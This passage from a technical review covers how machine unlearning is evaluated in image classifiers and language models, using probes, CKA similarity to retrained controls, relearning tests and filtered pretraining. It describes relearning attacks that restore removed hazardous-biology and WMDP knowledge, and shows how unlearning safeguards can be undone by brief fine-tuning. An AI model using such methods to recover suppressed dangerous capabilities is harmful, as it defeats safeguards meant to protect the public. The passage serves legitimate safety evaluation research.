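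*Erased, but Not Gone* proves the general version. If W is the last layer's weight matrix and z is a nonzero vector with Wz = 0, adding z to the features of every forgotten image changes the features but none of the outputs. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 512 features, and CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, so the vectors that satisfy Wz = 0 form a space of at least 502 dimensions.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) showed in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that a network can pass the usual output tests even if its hidden layers haven't changed. They applied seven unlearning methods to a CIFAR-10 classifier but let them change only the last layer, so the features stayed identical to those of the original network. With every method, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0.01% or less, while accuracy on the other classes stayed between 93% and 95%.

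The same thing seems to happen when the methods can change the whole network. In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class cluster around an average μ, and the last layer's weight vector for that class points towards μ. Gao and colleagues prove that if the averages stay fixed, unlearning by gradient ascent turns the forgotten class's weight vector to −(1 − γ)μ, with γ between 0 and 1, so it points directly away from that class's average features. Real unlearned networks showed a similar misalignment for the forgotten class and very little for the others.

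In a language model, the final hidden state has less room for information that doesn't affect the output. The output step of the small GPT-2 turns 768 numbers into about 50,000 token scores, so nearly every direction of that state can probably affect the scores. Information could still remain in earlier layers, or affect only the answers to untested prompts.

### Probes, and what the control already knows

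A linear probe tests whether information is easy to read from a hidden layer. Researchers freeze the network, train a new linear classifier on its features using the original labels, and measure how well this classifier recognises the forgotten class.

Gao and colleagues probed ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. The table shows probe accuracy on the forgotten classes for four unlearning methods. Random label trains the network on wrong labels for the forgotten images, and SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for those images. SCRUB pushes the network's predictions on them away from the original network's. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on them with ordinary training on the rest. Without a probe, none of these networks classified more than 5.5% of the forgotten images correctly.

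| Dataset and classes forgotten | Original | Retrained control | Random label | SalUn | SCRUB | NegGrad+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 class | 94% | 77% | 92% | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 classes | 94% | 67% | 90% | 90% | 78% | 74% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 class | 75% | 85% | 79% | 78% | 72% | 67% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 76% | 61% | 72% | 73% | 67% | 62% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 class | 61% | 46% | 58% | 56% | 56% | 58% |
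| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes | 66% | 30% | 58% | 57% | 57% | 55% |

The other columns should be compared with the control, because a network that has never trained on aeroplanes still learns features for wings, sky and straight edges from other classes, and the probe can combine these to recognise an aeroplane. On CIFAR-10, the probe's 92% for random label is therefore only 15 points above the control, and SCRUB and NegGrad+ are below it. On CIFAR-100 with one forgotten class, all four methods are below the control, so that test gives no evidence of leftover information. It is also noisy, since CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. The evidence is much stronger when the network has to forget many classes. With 20 forgotten Tiny-ImageNet classes, every method is at least 24 points above the control.

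Gao and colleagues respond to the control's high scores by trying to make unlearned models score lower. They fix the last layer's weights to the class averages, so that a method can't succeed by turning a weight vector away. With this change, the probe accuracy of UNSIR, another unlearning method, fell to 31% on CIFAR-10, far below the control's 77%. Such a low score may be desirable for removing a concept, but retraining would not have produced it. They write that their modified methods consistently score below the control, but random label with the same change scored 86%, and its network still recognised 81% of the forgotten images without a probe.

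Probe results from different papers aren't comparable either. *Erased, but Not Gone* also removed one class from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and its probe scored only 45% on the retrained model. The two teams trained their networks differently, and a probe's accuracy depends on how long it is trained. In both papers, though, probe accuracy on the SCRUB model was within 3 points of accuracy on that paper's control.

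### Comparing features with a population of retrained models

A probe checks for one kind of information, whereas a similarity measure compares the features as a whole. *Erased, but Not Gone* uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), as Speck and Shepard did for GPT-2. If X and Y hold the centred features of two models, with one row per image, then

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

Each entry of XXᵀ measures how similar two images' representations are in one model. The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries, so CKA is high when the same pairs of images have similar representations in both models.

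The paper proposes a criterion called retraining-consistent representation forgetting. An unlearned model meets it if its features are distributed like those of retrained models and have changed from the original model's features in the way that retraining would change them. Both conditions apply to forgotten and retained images.

To allow for differences between seeds, the researchers trained ten models without the forgotten class. On images of that class, the CKA between pairs of these models ranged from 0.777 to 0.836, which is the seed floor. They resampled the ten models 10,000 times and counted an unlearned model as inconsistent with retraining if it fell outside the resulting range at least 95% of the time. To check the test, they applied it to an eleventh retrained model, which passed five of the six comparisons and was inconclusive on the other. Six of the seven unlearning methods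 failed all six comparisons. The seventh, POUR-P, failed four and was inconclusive on two.

The original network had a CKA of 0.580 with the retrained models on forgotten images. After SCRUB, the CKA was 0.517, so unlearning had made the network's features less similar to those of the retrained models.

Another comparison uses the average shift in features from the original network to the new one. On forgotten images, SCRUB's shift pointed in almost the same direction as retraining's, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. On retained images, the cosine similarity was −0.28, compared with 0.44 to 0.65 between retrained models. SCRUB's shift on these images was also more than four times as large as retraining's. This damage to retained features would be easy to miss from accuracy alone, because SCRUB was still 99% accurate on the other classes.

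Subtracting one network's features from another's only makes sense if the two networks share coordinates. In the main experiment they probably did, because the networks started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100. Three of the four follow-up experiments did not use pretrained weights, and each compared the methods with a single retrained model, so I would trust their cosines less.

The paper also argues that the remaining difference lies mainly along the direction in which retraining moves the forgotten class. The researchers split each model's features into the part along this direction and the rest, then compared each part with the retrained models. For POUR-P and the related POUR-D, which were designed to alter features, the part along the direction matched unusually badly and the rest matched well. The original network had the same pattern, so these methods seem to leave part of the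 original trace in place. The claim is weaker for other methods. SSD, which shrinks the weights most important to the forgotten data, matched about as badly along a typical random direction as along this one, and two methods disrupted the features everywhere.

A mismatch doesn't by itself show that a model retains information about the forgotten class, because an unlearning method can change the features so much that they resemble neither the original model's nor a retrained model's. This is a reason to test whether the class can be recovered.

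### Relearning with the control as baseline

A relearning test trains a model briefly on some of the forgotten data, or on related text. As in Hu and colleagues' test on TOFU, the control learns from this data too. If S(t) is a model's score on the forgotten material after t steps, the evidence of residue is

excess = [S_unlearned(t) − S_unlearned(0)] − [S_control(t) − S_control(0)]

For example, SHRED's excess on TOFU was 0.10. *UNO* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison for image generators, using 50 training steps on 20 forgotten images.

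*Erased, but Not Gone* retrained its networks on just five forgotten images and counted the epochs (passes over those images) until they recognised 90% of the class's test images. The table shows the results alongside those of the other two tests. "Retained accuracy" is measured at recovery.

| Model | CKA on forgotten images | Probe accuracy | Epochs to relearn | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
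| Retrained | 0.800 | 45% | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) | 36–58% |
| SSD | 0.603 | 70% | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 70% | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 46% | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 75% | not reached (0 of 3 runs) | – |

SSD and POUR-D are the clearest cases of residue, since they relearned the class faster than any retrained model and kept most of their other abilities. SCRUB relearned it fastest, but by then it got every retained test image wrong, as would a network that labelled everything as the forgotten class. Amnesiac never relearned the class, even though a probe could read it from Amnesiac's features far better than from the control's, so slow relearning doesn't prove removal. With three runs per method, the exact ranges are rough.

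All these image experiments remove whole classes, which is more like removing a subject from a language model than removing one biography among hundreds. With a single biography removed, the control would still have trained on many similar texts.

### Relearning in language models

For language models, relearning tests are more common than probes, and show that forgotten material often returns. *BLUR* (2025) found that unlearned models regained some knowledge even after fine-tuning on harmless, loosely related text, and more when the text overlapped with the forget set. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned the WMDP material. The version trained with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, so a model can appear to resist relearning only because it is badly damaged.

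WMDP has no control to compare these gains against. TOFU does, and *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) ran the same relearning tests on it as on the unlearned models. With plain stochastic gradient descent, no model recovered anything, including the control. With Adafactor, all the models lost their general ability. Someone who had used only one of these optimizers might have concluded that every unlearning method was robust, or that none was.

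The starting score also matters, because a model that begins at 30% accuracy has less to regain than one that begins at 25%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore saved a checkpoint after every epoch of unlearning and compared methods using checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy on the forget set. It also measured recovery on held-out questions, which helps distinguish knowledge that returned from answers the model had just been taught.

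### Filtered pretraining as a baseline

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch with and without text related to hazardous biology. The models trained without that text show how slowly a model that never had this knowledge acquires it, though unlearning wasn't the paper's main subject.

The models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final stage with more instructional and specialist text. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage and 9.4% in the final stage. The weaker filter was identical in the main stage. In the final stage, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones, so only 5.0% were removed. The filtered models were trained on a little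 repeated data to reach the same number of tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which is applied to a finished model and works much like Representation Rerouting. They also tested a version of circuit breaking with added adversarial training. They then trained the models further on text about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the methods applied after training. They note that earlier safeguards of this kind usually fail within a few hundred steps.

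If a suppressed model recovers that quickly and a filtered one doesn't, the suppressed model is probably regaining something it had kept. But the training data of the filtered and unfiltered models differ in much more than hazardous text. A filter that removes one document in twelve also removes a lot of ordinary biology, and a model without that background may relearn slowly for that reason alone. The comparison may therefore overstate how much of the fast recovery comes from hazardous text.

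Filtering is also a limited safeguard, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. None of the defences withstood further training combined with such information.

### When a test misses a real deletion

A retrained model can also expose the opposite error, in which a test detects no change even though the data is gone. To look for such errors, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained 502 models on photographs of aircraft and pets. Each retrained image model started from the same weights as the original and was trained on the same batches, minus one photograph. These are strict minimal pairs, at least for the fine-tuning stage.

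The evaluator had to detect the missing photograph from the model's responses while keeping false alarms to 5%. It missed many deletions. For 7.8% of the targets, it succeeded only when it had access to features beyond those that the original classifier's last layer uses. One photograph of a cocker spaniel became detectable with 256 dimensions instead of 36, and false alarms occurred on 2 of 50 models that had trained on it. With 384 dimensions or more, false alarms exceeded 5%. A photograph of a bulldog remained undetectable at every number of dimensions tested. Each photograph had only one retrained model, so these cases don't give reliable detection rates.

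Whether an evaluator detects a deletion can depend on what it measures. In an artificial task, Luo and colleagues trained a small model to generate every combination of 16 colours and 16 shapes equally often, then removed one of the 256 combinations and retrained. If the red circle is missing, we would expect 60 red items in 1,020 samples instead of 64, a difference easily lost in random variation. Removing the red triangle would lower the number of red items by the same amount. Evaluators that counted colours and shapes separately could not reliably identify a single deletion. Counting combinations made all 256 deletions detectable, because the red circle, for example, appears about four times in the original model's samples and practically never in the retrained model's.

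Luo and colleagues also prove a limit for evaluators that give each of n possible deletions its own linear score. If the score for one item responds to the deletion of any other item with at most a fraction ρ of its proper response, the measurements must contain at least

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

independent dimensions. For 256 items and ρ = 0.1, that is 73. Separate colour and shape counts provide only 30, so no linear score could have been this selective for every item.

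A score that responds to just one member of a forget set can also look accurate if researchers test it only against deletions of unrelated items. With 16 items, Luo and colleagues could find a sufficiently selective linear score for each of the 120 possible pairs under that easy test, but for none of them once they added incomplete deletions, which removed only one member of the pair.

They then scored approximate unlearning methods on the 256 combinations. The best method in the main comparison succeeded for only 17% of them. The methods failed mostly because they also disturbed combinations they should have kept. According to the abstract, only retraining succeeded for every target, but in a longer test five configurations also did, each using 800 updates, as many as retraining from scratch.

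### A fair internal comparison for language models

The image experiments suggest how to run these tests on a pair of language models. Researchers need several controls to establish a seed floor, plus one more to test as if it were an unlearned model. If the test finds residue in that extra control, the test is faulty. They should also check that the test can distinguish the treated model from the controls, since otherwise an unlearned model's passing it means little.

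The obstacle is compute. The ten retrained image classifiers took about one GPU-hour in total, while ten controls like *Hubble*'s 8-billion-parameter model would take about 76,000, even on the smaller corpus. Controls take much less compute when the forget set was learned in fine-tuning, and if they start from the same base model, with different data orders, they are also more likely to share coordinates. For text that first appears late in pretraining, researchers could branch the controls from a checkpoint saved before that point.

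Probes should be trained in the same way on the treated, control and unlearned models. A probe trained to predict a person's birthplace from the hidden state at the end of their name may do better than chance even on a model that never saw the biography, because names correlate with nationality. Only accuracy above the control's suggests that the biography left a trace. The probe should be tested on people left out of its own training data, so that it can't score well by memorising the answers.

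Weight distance can't replace these comparisons. Training on random characters moved GPT-2's weights as far as training on prose did, and in Gao and colleagues' last-layer experiment, the weights changed without altering the features.
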